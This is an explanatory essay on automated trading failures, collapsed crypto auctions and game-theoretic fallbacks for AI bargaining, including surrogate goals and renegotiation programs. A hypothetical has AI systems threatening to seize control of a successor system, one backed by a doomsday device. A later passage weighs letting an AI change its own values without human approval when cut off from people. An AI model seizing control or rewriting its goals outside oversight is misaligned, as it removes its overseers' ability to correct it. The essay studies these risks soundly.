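1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which accounted for about 98% of such trades on the exchange. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran down until hardly any remained.
3. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange valued their positions at the prices in its nearly empty order book, concluded that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
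4. B2C2's program had too few orders to calculate from, so it used the backup price. Its offers soon became the cheapest available.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 at the market rate. The buyers didn't have that much bitcoin, so the exchange left them with negative balances. Nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades. Its only human traders were its two founders, who monitored trades from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. London winter time, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019).

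US stock markets had a similar problem on a much larger scale in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Market makers had to offer to buy and sell at all times. A firm that wanted to stop trading could satisfy this rule with a "stub quote", an offer it expected nobody to accept, such as one to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. That afternoon prices fell quickly and many firms withdrew. Orders to trade at the best available price used up the remaining serious offers and were then matched with stub quotes.

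The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) listed 326 securities, of which 227 were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments whose shares trade like a company's. The exchanges later cancelled trades in more than a quarter of all such funds, and most of the cancelled trades were at stub quotes.

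Someone chose each of these prices to keep a program running or to comply with a rule, and the price was harmless as long as better offers were available. A carrier's agent could create the same hazard if a marketplace requires it to answer every request. When it has no truck free, it might quote $100,000 a pallet, and a bakery's agent told to take the best available offer might accept.

It would be safer for a program to stop quoting when it runs out of data. But this makes the market riskier for everyone else, since extreme prices are more likely when there are fewer offers. The buyer can also protect itself with a limit order, which sets the most it will pay. Quoine's automatic purchases had no limit. With one, the exchange would have had to wait for a reasonable offer while the loans remained unpaid, but that seems much better than buying at 250 times the going rate.

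### Quoine's attempt to reverse the trades

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account. B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms said that filling an order was "irreversible". Quoine lost at trial in 2019 and lost its appeal on the contract claim in 2020, by four judges to one. The majority rejected each of its main arguments:

| Quoine's argument | The majority's answer |
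|---|---|
| A notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value" | Quoine had posted the notice four weeks earlier as a statement of risks, without telling users that it changed their contract |
| The contract implicitly allowed it to reverse trades at abnormal prices after a technical fault | This would contradict the irreversibility clause, which bound Quoine as well as its users |
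| The buyers were mistaken about the price | They were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, and B2C2 neither knew this nor should have known |

The notice wouldn't have helped Quoine even if it had been part of the contract. The judges read it as covering cases where the exchange's system produced a price that the customer had not intended, but here the programs had quoted and accepted prices exactly as instructed. The judges also refused to read the notice as letting Quoine cancel any trade it found unreasonable.

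The argument about mistake was harder, because it depends on what the other party knew, and no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority instead asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept his backup price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They considered the period from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, so the test would also cover a programmer who discovers a fault and lets the program keep running to profit from it. The appeal judges accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

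Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of that. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't agree to be bound by obvious malfunctions. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because the error was plain and nobody had argued that a reversal would harm B2C2 or an outsider. Quoine's carelessness didn't change his mind, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

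Mance's result is fairer on these facts, but his rule leaves every automated trade open to challenge until someone has looked at it, and software can pass on the proceeds long before then. B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. The remedy was also difficult, because the price of bitcoin had since risen so much that ordering Quoine to hand over the bitcoin would have caused it substantial hardship. The trial judge declined to make that order and left the amount of damages to a later stage.

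The majority's test suits programs like B2C2's, which always give the same output for the same input, so the programmer's purpose explains the price. It would be much harder to apply to a language model that chooses a price by itself. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test may be easier to use in such cases because it doesn't depend on what anyone intended when writing the software. Companies that let AI agents trade should agree on terms in advance rather than wait for the law to settle. Quoine could have avoided the dispute with a properly agreed clause specifying which prices were too extreme to stand and how soon it had to cancel trades made at those prices.

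### A cancellation rule written after the close

In 2010, US exchanges had the power to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they decided how to apply it to the flash crash of 6 May only after the crash had happened. As the markets closed that day, exchange officials agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% away from that of the last trade at or before 2:40, as the chair of the SEC told Congress five days later.

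Suppose a share last traded at $40 before 2:40. An investor who sold it for $15 at 2:47 got it back, because that price was 62.5% below $40. If the investor had sold it for $17, the sale would have stood, because that price was only 57.5% below $40, and the investor would have lost $23.

The rule could also hurt traders who had done nothing wrong. For example, a firm might have bought the share at $15 and resold it at $35 as prices recovered, for an apparent profit of $20. If the exchanges then cancelled the purchase but not the sale, the firm would owe a share it no longer had. If the price had returned to $40, replacing the share would turn the profit into a $5 loss. This loss could fall on firms that were willing to buy, which the market had lacked at 2:47.

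Many of the traders the regulators interviewed complained about the 60% threshold and how opaquely the exchanges had applied it. In their joint findings, the regulators warned that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms less willing to trade. Firms that fear cancellation withdraw sooner, so a rule made after one crash can deepen the next.

Any threshold for cancelling erroneous trades will seem arbitrary to someone just on the wrong side of it, but announcing it beforehand at least lets traders plan around it. In September 2010, the SEC approved rules that fixed these thresholds in advance, including a price deviation of 30% for events that affect more than 20 stocks. Two months later it approved a ban on stub quotes, which requires market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price in the market.

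### Pausing the market

A trading halt is meant to prevent bad trades, so that nobody has to decide which ones to cancel. On 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard paused the most heavily traded stock-index future for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. According to the regulators' findings, the future's price stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover. But the pause applied only to that market, and many individual shares and funds kept falling and reached their stub quotes over the next few minutes.

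US exchanges now also halt trading in individual stocks. Under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which they began to introduce in 2013, a stock can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during the main part of the day. If trading can't return to the band within 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. This gives people and programs time to check whether something has really happened to the company, and gives other buyers time to arrive.

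A marketplace for AI agents could borrow this idea, but it would need to suspend deadlines as well as trading. Otherwise, the halt itself could cause a default. Suppose the marketplace halts all activity from 11:30 to 12:30 on Friday after a fault, but the carrier's noon deadline still applies. If the pallet of flour reaches the dock at 11:45 but the delivery isn't recorded until the halt ends, the program holding the carrier's deposit will treat the flour as undelivered.

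### Auctions without bidders

On 12 March 2020, as fears about the coronavirus pandemic spread, US stock exchanges halted all trading for 15 minutes. The Ethereum blockchain has no mechanism for halting trading, and programs that had to sell ether kept running while it lost more than half its value.

Many of those programs belonged to MakerDAO, an automated lending system. Borrowers lock ether in a "vault" and receive DAI, a token designed to be worth one dollar. If the ether's value drops below 150% of the debt, a program can auction the ether to recover the DAI. The system relies on programs called keepers to bid against each other in these auctions.

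MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* explains that a rush of transactions congested the network and drove up its fees. Many transactions arrived late or failed, which the keepers had not expected. Some bidders paid high enough fees to get their bids through, faced no competition, and won the ether for zero or barely more.

Take an illustrative vault with 10.8 ether and a debt of 1,000 DAI, and ignore fees and penalties. With ether at $136, the collateral is worth $1,469:

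| | Winner pays | Winner gets | Owner gets back | Debt left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive auction | 1,000 DAI | 7.5 ether, worth $1,020 | 3.3 ether, worth $449 | None |
| Only one bidder | 0 DAI | 10.8 ether, worth $1,469 | Nothing | 1,000 DAI |

Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimates that bidders won over $8 million in ether with zero bids, and that over $4.5 million in DAI was left without backing. The auctions ran without the borrowers' help, but they failed one of the basic tests of a fallback term because the bidders they relied on were absent.

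Late price updates made matters worse for borrowers. MakerDAO gave an hour's notice before changing its official ether price, to leave time to catch a faulty price. DeFi Saver (2020), a service that automatically repaired its customers' vaults, reports that at noon the official price was due to fall from $168 to $166 within the hour, although most exchanges were already below $140. Updates then stopped for two hours, and the next one was for $136.

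DeFi Saver's program acted when a vault's collateral fell to a level its owner had chosen, typically 170% or 175% of the debt. At a price of $166, the vault in the example stood at 179%, so the program did not act. At $136, it would stand at 147%, already low enough for an auction. The drop threatened to push 80 of 280 vaults past the range in which the program could act. The rule relied on prices falling in small steps, which they usually do but did not that day.

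A minimum price would have stopped the giveaways, but unsold collateral can keep losing value. Ether fell to about $88 that day, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). At that price, the 10.8 ether would have been worth about $950, which is less than the debt but much better than nothing. A minimum that dropped gradually with the market price would have been a sensible compromise, if the price updates could get through.

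As with the cancelled stock trades, the people affected learned afterwards who would bear the losses. The Block reported in September 2020 that MakerDAO had decided not to compensate vault owners, who had received up to $2.5 million less in collateral than they might have if the auctions had worked. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that the auctions worked well most of the time and that the community appeared to have fixed most of the causes of the failure. MakerDAO had also replaced the auction design by then, though Kjaeer thought the new one needed more study.

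### Deadlines that expire together

The rush that caught MakerDAO's keepers was bad luck, but *Flood & Loot* (Harris and Zohar, 2020) shows how an attacker could cause one on purpose. The paper studies the Lightning Network, which lets people make many Bitcoin payments without recording each one on the blockchain. Two parties lock up money in a "channel" and keep a running account of how much each owns. If one stops cooperating, the other can close the channel and claim its share on the blockchain.

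A payment can also pass through an intermediary, which pays the recipient and then uses the same secret to collect from the sender, as in a time-locked swap. If the sender doesn't respond, the intermediary has to publish its claim on the blockchain before a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the sender can take the money back, and the intermediary loses what it paid the recipient.

This fallback works when one sender goes silent, but it can fail when too many claims are published at once, because the blockchain has limited room. An attacker can cause this by giving thousands of payments the same deadline and then going silent, so that every intermediary publishes its claims at the same time. Harris and Zohar tested this attack on a private copy of the network. With 100 channels, each carrying 483 unfinished payments, the intermediaries had 48,300 claims to publish and lost 7,402 of them.

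Those figures imply that about 40,900 claims could fit into the 10 blocks (roughly 100 minutes at Bitcoin's usual pace) that the intermediaries had left. Eighty-five full channels produce 41,055 claims, slightly more than would fit. This is consistent with Harris and Zohar's calculation that an attack on 85 channels is certain to succeed in part, even if the victims' claims fill every block. In practice, other users also need block space, so fewer channels would be enough.

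The intermediaries had less time than they needed to have. The default settings of the three main Lightning programs in 2020 were:

| Program | Blocks it could use to claim | Blocks before the deadline when it starts | Unfinished payments allowed per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Lightning | 14 | 7 | 30 |
| LND | 40 | 10 | 483 |
| Eclair | 144 | 6 | 30 |

Most of the network ran LND, which left three-quarters of its time unused. At the rate in the simulation, 40 blocks would have held about 164,000 claims. Starting earlier means closing some channels with honest partners who are just slow, but Harris and Zohar expect this to be rare because honest partners usually answer within seconds. They also suggest starting earlier when a channel has more money at stake, and allowing fewer unfinished payments with strangers.

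Other remedies have worse side effects. A low cap on unfinished payments limits the number of claims but makes a channel easier to clog with payments that never finish. Requiring each intermediary to collect its own money before it settles with the next party would protect it from this theft, but one unresponsive sender could then force every channel along a route to close, and a route can have up to 20 intermediaries. Harris and Zohar conclude that the weakness is partly inherent in deadlines of this kind and that no remedy removes it completely. A later paper, *Mass Exit Attacks on the Lightning Network* (2022), cites two studies of related dangers, one on congestion that threatens the whole network and the other on mass exits from Plasma, a different system for moving transactions off a blockchain.

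Agreements can compete for a marketplace's capacity to settle disputes, just as they can for space on a blockchain. In the flour deal, the carrier gets the money if the marketplace doesn't rule on an objection in time. Suppose the marketplace can rule on 40 disputes over a weekend. If 100 bakeries object one Friday, 60 of them will pay regardless of what was delivered. A dishonest carrier could wait for a busy Friday to deliver cheap flour. The marketplace could stagger its deadlines across the week, or extend them automatically when it has more disputes than it can handle, as long as the contracts allow for this before the first dispute arrives.

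## Fallbacks for when bargaining fails

Escrow, timeouts and trading halts don't help agents that never reach a deal. When the bakery and the carrier both refuse to move on price, they forgo a combined $120. Other clashes do far more harm, because one side has committed to doing damage if it doesn't get its way.

Both sides could keep their demands but agree in advance on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. But a milder outcome can change how they bargain.

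### How a softer crash can leave both drivers worse off

In the earlier game of chicken, each driver lost 10 if neither swerved. Suppose both cars now have bumpers that cut this loss to 4:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −4, −4 |

If both drivers behave as before, the bumpers can only help. But a milder crash makes going straight more tempting. It is now the better choice if the other driver's chance of going straight is below one in four, whereas before that chance had to be below one in ten.

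The game has one stable outcome that treats the drivers alike, in which each goes straight just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going straight and swerving. Without bumpers, each goes straight 10% of the time, they crash in 1% of games, and each loses 0.1 on average. With bumpers, each goes straight 25% of the time, they crash in about 6% of games, and each loses 0.25 on average, so the bumpers make both drivers worse off.

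Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, looked for changes that avoid this problem. In their model, owners send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each owner tells its representative to play the real game as well as it can. The owners can instead agree to restrict which strategies their representatives consider and to have them value the outcomes differently than the owners do. In the car game, the owners could fit the bumpers but tell both representatives to treat a crash as a loss of 10. The representatives would face the same choice as before, so they should drive as before, and the owners would lose only 4 in any crash.

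A change like this is a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and "safe" means that this holds whatever strategies the parties started with. In symbols, let p be the list of strategies that the agents would otherwise use, f(p) the changed list, and U_i the payoff to agent i. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

U_i(f(p)) ≥ U_i(p) for every agent i and every p,

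and at least one agent does strictly better for some p. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split, or even on how the bargaining would have gone without the change.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's version requires that the representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way.

### Three ways to soften a clash

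A renegotiation program is a set of instructions that contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and adds a fallback to it. In pseudocode, it looks roughly like this:

```
if the other side also uses a renegotiation program:
    find the outcome of the two base strategies
    if that outcome is a conflict
       and both programs propose the same better outcome:
        carry out the better outcome
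    else:
        carry out the original outcome
else:
    follow the base strategy
```

In an extreme example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor system, and each will try to seize control if the talks fail. A demands a 50% share for its own values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands can't both be met, so the device goes off.

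With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so the talks still fail. But both programs then propose that the two systems fight for control without doomsday devices, and because the proposals match, the systems do so. This result is grim, but better for both than a doomsday device going off. If only one system had a renegotiation program, that program would follow its base strategy and the device would go off as before.

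Surrogate goals give threats a harmless target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent adopt an otherwise meaningless goal as a "honeypot", so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that goal.

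Suppose a company designs the agent guarding its customer database to care as much about a file of random numbers as about the database. A ransomware gang can threaten to destroy either one, and the agent is equally likely to pay. The gang prefers to threaten the file because destroying random numbers attracts less attention from the police. If the agent refuses to pay and the gang carries out its threat, the company loses nothing of value. The design doesn't leave the gang worse off, so the gang has no reason to resist it.

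The decoy has a cost, however. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) points out that a target weakens its bargaining position if its surrogate goal makes threats cheaper to carry out. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost the target T and the gang C, and that α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. The Nash bargaining solution, the formula that split the difference in Cognizant's arbiter, picks the ransom R that maximises

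(αT − R) × (αC + R),

which gives R = α(T − C) / 2. If T is $10,000, C is $2,000 and α is one half, the ransom is $2,000. If destroying the decoy costs the gang only $1,000, the ransom rises to $2,250. The company therefore pays $250 more whenever the agent gives in, and saves $10,000 whenever the gang carries out its threat. On these figures, the decoy is worthwhile if the gang carries out more than about one threat in 40.

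The company would like the decoy to be only slightly more attractive than the database, since an unattractive decoy would not deflect the threat and an overly attractive one would raise the ransom. But the company may not know how the gang compares the two. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this lack of information as one of two main obstacles.

The third method is to honour the result of a simulated conflict. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two parties, A and B, who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They agree to a lottery that gives A the territory with the same probability that A would have won the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, A would win 70% of the time, and each side would suffer losses worth 30 in a war. The expected value of fighting is 40 for A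 and 0 for B, while the lottery is worth 70 to A and 30 to B.

Each side has an expected gain of 30 before the draw, but the loser may be tempted to fight. If A loses the lottery, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 40 to it. Simulated conflict therefore requires a credible commitment to accept the result. DiGiovanni cites precedents such as single combat, in which champions fought on behalf of their armies, but warns that they differ from the AI case in important ways.

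### Why an agent would choose to renegotiate

Agents may not each choose to adopt an improvement, even if it benefits everyone once they have all adopted it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines that choice. In its model, the owners submit programs at the same time, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Each owner tries to get the highest average payoff given its beliefs, which can be wrong, about what the other will submit.

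Their example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners, who have three possible slots:

| Slots chosen | Owner A gets | Owner B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each owner may expect the other's assistant to hold out for its favourite slot but give way to an assistant that never budges. Both owners then submit such assistants, and the meeting doesn't happen. If both assistants also had instructions to fall back to slot 3 after a clash, each owner would get 1 instead of 0.

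Suppose owner A is deciding whether to add such a fallback to its assistant's strategy. There are three cases:

| B's program | Effect of A's fallback |
|---|---|
| Doesn't renegotiate | None, if B's program responds to A's as it would have without the fallback |
| Renegotiates but proposes something else | None, because both follow their base strategies |
| Renegotiates and proposes the same outcome | Both do at least as well, and better after a clash |

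The fallback never hurts A, so A has no reason to leave it out, provided A is certain that B won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues state this assumption formally. They consider it plausible because A's program treats a B that doesn't renegotiate exactly as it would without the fallback, so B has no reason to respond differently. They also assume that an owner who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

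The second case is a serious problem because the two sides may insist on different improvements. In the territorial dispute, A might accept only a lottery at 70%, while B accepts only one at 50%. Each prefers either lottery to war, but they fight because they can't agree on which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it's much like the bargaining problem the fallback was meant to solve.

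DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by having each program submit a list of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the lists overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. A program can also adjust its list after reading how the other side chooses its own. This helps because a fixed list can backfire. For example, if A always includes slot 3 as a precaution, the rule might pick slot 3 even when the lists already share an outcome A prefers.

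### How much renegotiation can guarantee

With these lists, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent can secure a minimum payoff. This floor is the agent's lowest payoff among all the efficient outcomes, meaning those in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them. The worst of these for each owner gives a payoff of 1, so each agent's floor is 1.

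An online account of the result applies the floor to two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If they can't agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. Every division of the whole territory is efficient, and the worst one for either country gives it nothing. The floor is therefore zero, which is 50 better than war. This guarantees that each country does at least as well as if it had given in completely, but it doesn't guarantee either country any of the territory's value.

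In the flour deal, the floor doesn't help either party. The bakery's worst efficient outcome is to pay the carrier $360, which is what it would pay someone else if the talks failed. The carrier's worst efficient outcome is to accept $240, which is what its other load is worth. The floor helps only when failed talks would leave a party worse off than giving in completely, as in a war or after a ruinous threat, so it wouldn't recover the $120 that the bakery and the carrier together lose by being stubborn.

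The proof also assumes that when A adds outcomes to its list to secure the floor, A is certain that B won't respond by removing outcomes A prefers. The added outcomes give B no more than its own floor or what it would have got anyway, whichever is higher, so B seems to have nothing to gain by forcing A to accept one of them.

This also explains why the guarantee stops at the floor. Suppose A hopes to get 80 of the territory's 100 units but adds an even split to its list in case B refuses. B might have settled for 20, but once its program reads that A will accept 50, it can remove the 80–20 division from its own list and get the even split. This offer leaves A worse off, so A may prefer not to offer anything above B's floor.

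More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider agents that must improve on the last outcome in every round. If each expects the other to concede nearly everything by the end, each offers as little as it can in the meantime. With some beliefs, both agents end up only slightly above the floor, however many rounds there are. Agents with other beliefs can do much better, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

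The other conditions, according to Macé and colleagues, are that the agents commit independently of each other, that every commitment is fully credible, and that both sides know what each outcome is worth to the other. They expect the last condition to be easy to relax. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument holds without independent commitments, though this still needs checking. Full credibility looks harder to achieve, given how opaque language models are to one another.

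### Raising demands because failure costs less

A renegotiation program preserves whatever demand its owner puts into it, but the owner may choose a higher demand because the program will make any conflict less harmful. An agent that expects the other side to do this may refuse to take part, and then neither side benefits from the program.

DiGiovanni describes two tests that an agent's demand could pass to reassure the other side. The first, participation independence, requires the agent to demand the same as it would if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. The other side then has no reason to stay out, since joining doesn't worsen its bargaining position. In the model with simultaneous programs, every agent passes this test because it sets its demand without knowing whether the other side has joined.

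The second test, which DiGiovanni provisionally calls foreknowledge independence, is stricter. The agent has to demand the same as it would if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent passes the first test but fails the second if it demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had expected a clash to be costly.

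DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second test is necessary, but it seems the more important one for preventing damage. If the agent demands 60% because it expects renegotiation to limit the damage, and the other side turns out not to have a renegotiation program, the extra 10% could cause actual conflict. The test is also harder to check, because it depends on what the agent would have done with different beliefs.

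Surrogate goals may be a practical way to pass it. If the company gives its agent the decoy goal first and then lets the agent set its own bargaining policy, the agent values the decoy and won't take extra risks with it. If the company sets the policy first, it does so knowing the gang will probably attack something worthless.

### Exploiting a guaranteed fallback

The *Update for readers* acknowledges a weakness that Lukas Finnveden found in the argument for the payoff floor. In the published method, an agent adds the floor to its list unconditionally, and the other side can exploit this.

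In the earlier territorial dispute, suppose B can settle for 40 or hold out for 80. If A refuses the higher demand and has no fallback, they go to war and B loses 50, so holding out is worthwhile for B only if the chance of refusal is below 31%. If A always offers the floor, a refusal leaves B with 0 instead of the 40 it could have settled for. Holding out is then worthwhile up to a 50% chance of refusal, so A's offer encourages B to be tougher.

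The proof assumes that B won't respond this way, so it still holds, but the assumption becomes much less plausible. The proposed repair is for A to offer the floor only if B bargains no harder than it would have otherwise. If B holds out, it loses the fallback and risks war again. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

A conditional offer also requires A to know how B would otherwise have bargained. An agent with less information might rely on a cruder signal, such as whether the other side uses these fallbacks. It might then demand more from everyone who does, which would give agents a reason not to use them.

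### Better than which default?

Oesterheld has raised a different problem with his own earlier work, and DiGiovanni calls this problem the "justification gap". The original paper proves that a safe improvement is better for both owners than telling their representatives to play the real game, but not that it is better than the owners' other options.

In the car game, owner A could tell its representative to always go straight. If B's representative sees this and swerves, A gets 1 every time, which may be more than it would get from the bumpers and the agreed instructions. A would then have no reason to care that the agreement beats the default, because A never intended to use the default.

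One reply is to drop the privileged default. A renegotiation program can contain any base strategy, including "always go straight". If both owners choose that strategy and add the bumpers as a fallback, their cars still crash, but each owner loses 4 instead of 10. This is a good answer if each owner believes the other won't punish them for adding the fallback, so it depends on the same assumptions about beliefs as before.

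Oesterheld suggests that an agent first decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and only then consider other commitments. If it adopted the goal, it would make any later choices with that goal already in place. This removes the comparison with an arbitrary default, but only for agents that haven't yet committed to anything else.

### Agreements that outsiders can check

The original scheme is hard to enforce because the owners have to prove what their representatives care about. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look instead for improvements that rely only on promises about visible behaviour, so that the other side or a court can see if someone breaks one.

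The simplest promise is to give up certain actions, which is called disarmament. But finding a set of actions whose removal safely helps everyone is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Another approach is a token game, in which the parties play out their dispute on paper. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries claim a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. Each writes down its choice, they reveal the choices together, and they then do whatever their agreement prescribes for that combination. If both write "navy", the agreement might prescribe a lottery between sharing control and fighting. The countries can play the token game themselves, so nobody has to inspect a representative's motives.

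The lottery has to keep some risk of a fight, because a harmless result would encourage both countries to write "navy". Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to strike this balance when the parties can also pay each other. In their version of chicken, driver B has an extra option to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose it alone, because swerving always earns B more. But the agreement can use it:

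| Choices on paper | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |

The agreement changes every payoff from v to 0.5v + 2.5. This halves the gap between a crash and the other results, but also halves what a driver can gain by daring. With or without the agreement, daring is worthwhile only if the other driver's chance of daring is below one in six. The drivers should therefore make the same choices as before, and neither can end up worse off. This was not true of the bumpers, because they changed only one of the four results.

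Sauerberg and Oesterheld also find that the ability to destroy value can help. An agreement sometimes has to stop one party from gaining, because a gain in only one outcome would change that party's incentives. In two-party games, however, if a token game without this ability offers no improvement, adding it can benefit only one party.

### Selling the risk of a clash

If the game is symmetric and the drivers have no option like B's concession, payments between them can't help, because every result except a crash already gives them a total of 6, the most they can get. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside investor.

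The drivers write down their choices and never actually crash. If both write "dare", they choose a result worth 6 in total and pay the investor 24, which leaves each of them with −9, the same as in a real crash. If they write any other pair of choices, the investor gets nothing. In return, the investor pays them a fixed sum in advance, which they split equally.

If the investor expects each driver to dare one time in six, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds. Each driver collects a third whatever happens, and both still face the same choices. Their total average payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this the reverse of ordinary insurance because the drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out if things go badly.

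The scheme needs several safeguards. The drivers must not commit to daring before the sale, since this would make the contract look more valuable. The investor must not be able to influence their choices, because it profits from a clash. The drivers shouldn't learn the price until they have chosen, because it might reveal how likely the investor thinks a clash is. An escrow program could hold the money until then. As with a withdrawal penalty, the drivers must be able to pay what they would owe, which is 24 if they both dare.

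### How often these improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods, apart from the outside investor, on random games between two players. They generated 50,000 games of each size from three to nine options per player, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The last column here leaves out games where only one player could gain:

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both players could gain |
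|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Changing what representatives value | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Changing what representatives value, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, able to destroy value | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments look far better than the alternatives in the first column, but most of their advantage comes from improvements that help only one player. The other player loses nothing by agreeing, but has no reason to agree either and might ask for a favour in return. When improvements must help both players, token games with payments do only slightly better than the original approach with payments.

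Payments find an improvement most often, but they also make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they let the players shift gains between themselves. Negotiations tend to be easier when the players instead change what their representatives value.

Random games are a rough guide to real disputes, which usually have more structure. The figures also depend on how many poor options the players rule out before they start. When they rule out more, safe improvements become more common under every method, by 11% to 54% in relative terms.

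### Commitments that rule out a softer fallback

An earlier commitment can prevent an agent from adopting one of these fallbacks when it needs it. Suppose the carrier's owner programs its agent to demand at least $340 and ignore every proposal after a refusal. The agent then can't renegotiate, even if the other side offers something better for both. Two systems that have each locked in a demand for 60% of a resource can't renegotiate either, unless they built in a fallback at the start.

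DiGiovanni worries that a reasonable safety rule could have a similar effect. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, since a system that rewrites its own goals could become dangerous. But if a war had killed or cut off the people who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, but the system itself would decide whether the exception applied, with nobody available to check. It would be safer for the developers to approve a specific surrogate goal, or a renegotiation program, before deploying the system.

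A commitment can also leave the fallback available but remove the other side's reason to accept it. If an agent fixes an aggressive demand and only later adopts a surrogate goal, the other side may suspect that the agent chose the demand because it expected failed bargaining to be less harmful. So the order of commitments matters as well as their content.

Little evidence exists yet on how current AI models handle these choices. In April 2026, DiGiovanni set out plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, fail to suggest a safe improvement when one is clearly appropriate, or misunderstand how such improvements work. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni's later guide in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) covers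 how to run the tests and what should count as a clear failure.

DiGiovanni has so far reported only an informal impression, without figures, that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. They did help with some conceptual tasks, and newer models may do better. DiGiovanni also expects clear failures to appear in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining situations, so a test would need many varied scenarios to find them. In the meantime, developers could easily include good explanations of these methods in their models' training data.

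## Committing and withdrawing when time is short

An agent that commits to a demand early may later be unable to use a softer fallback. It would usually do better to wait and learn more, but waiting gives the other side time to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this pressure could lead AI systems to make binding commitments before they have thought them through, with disastrous results for everyone.

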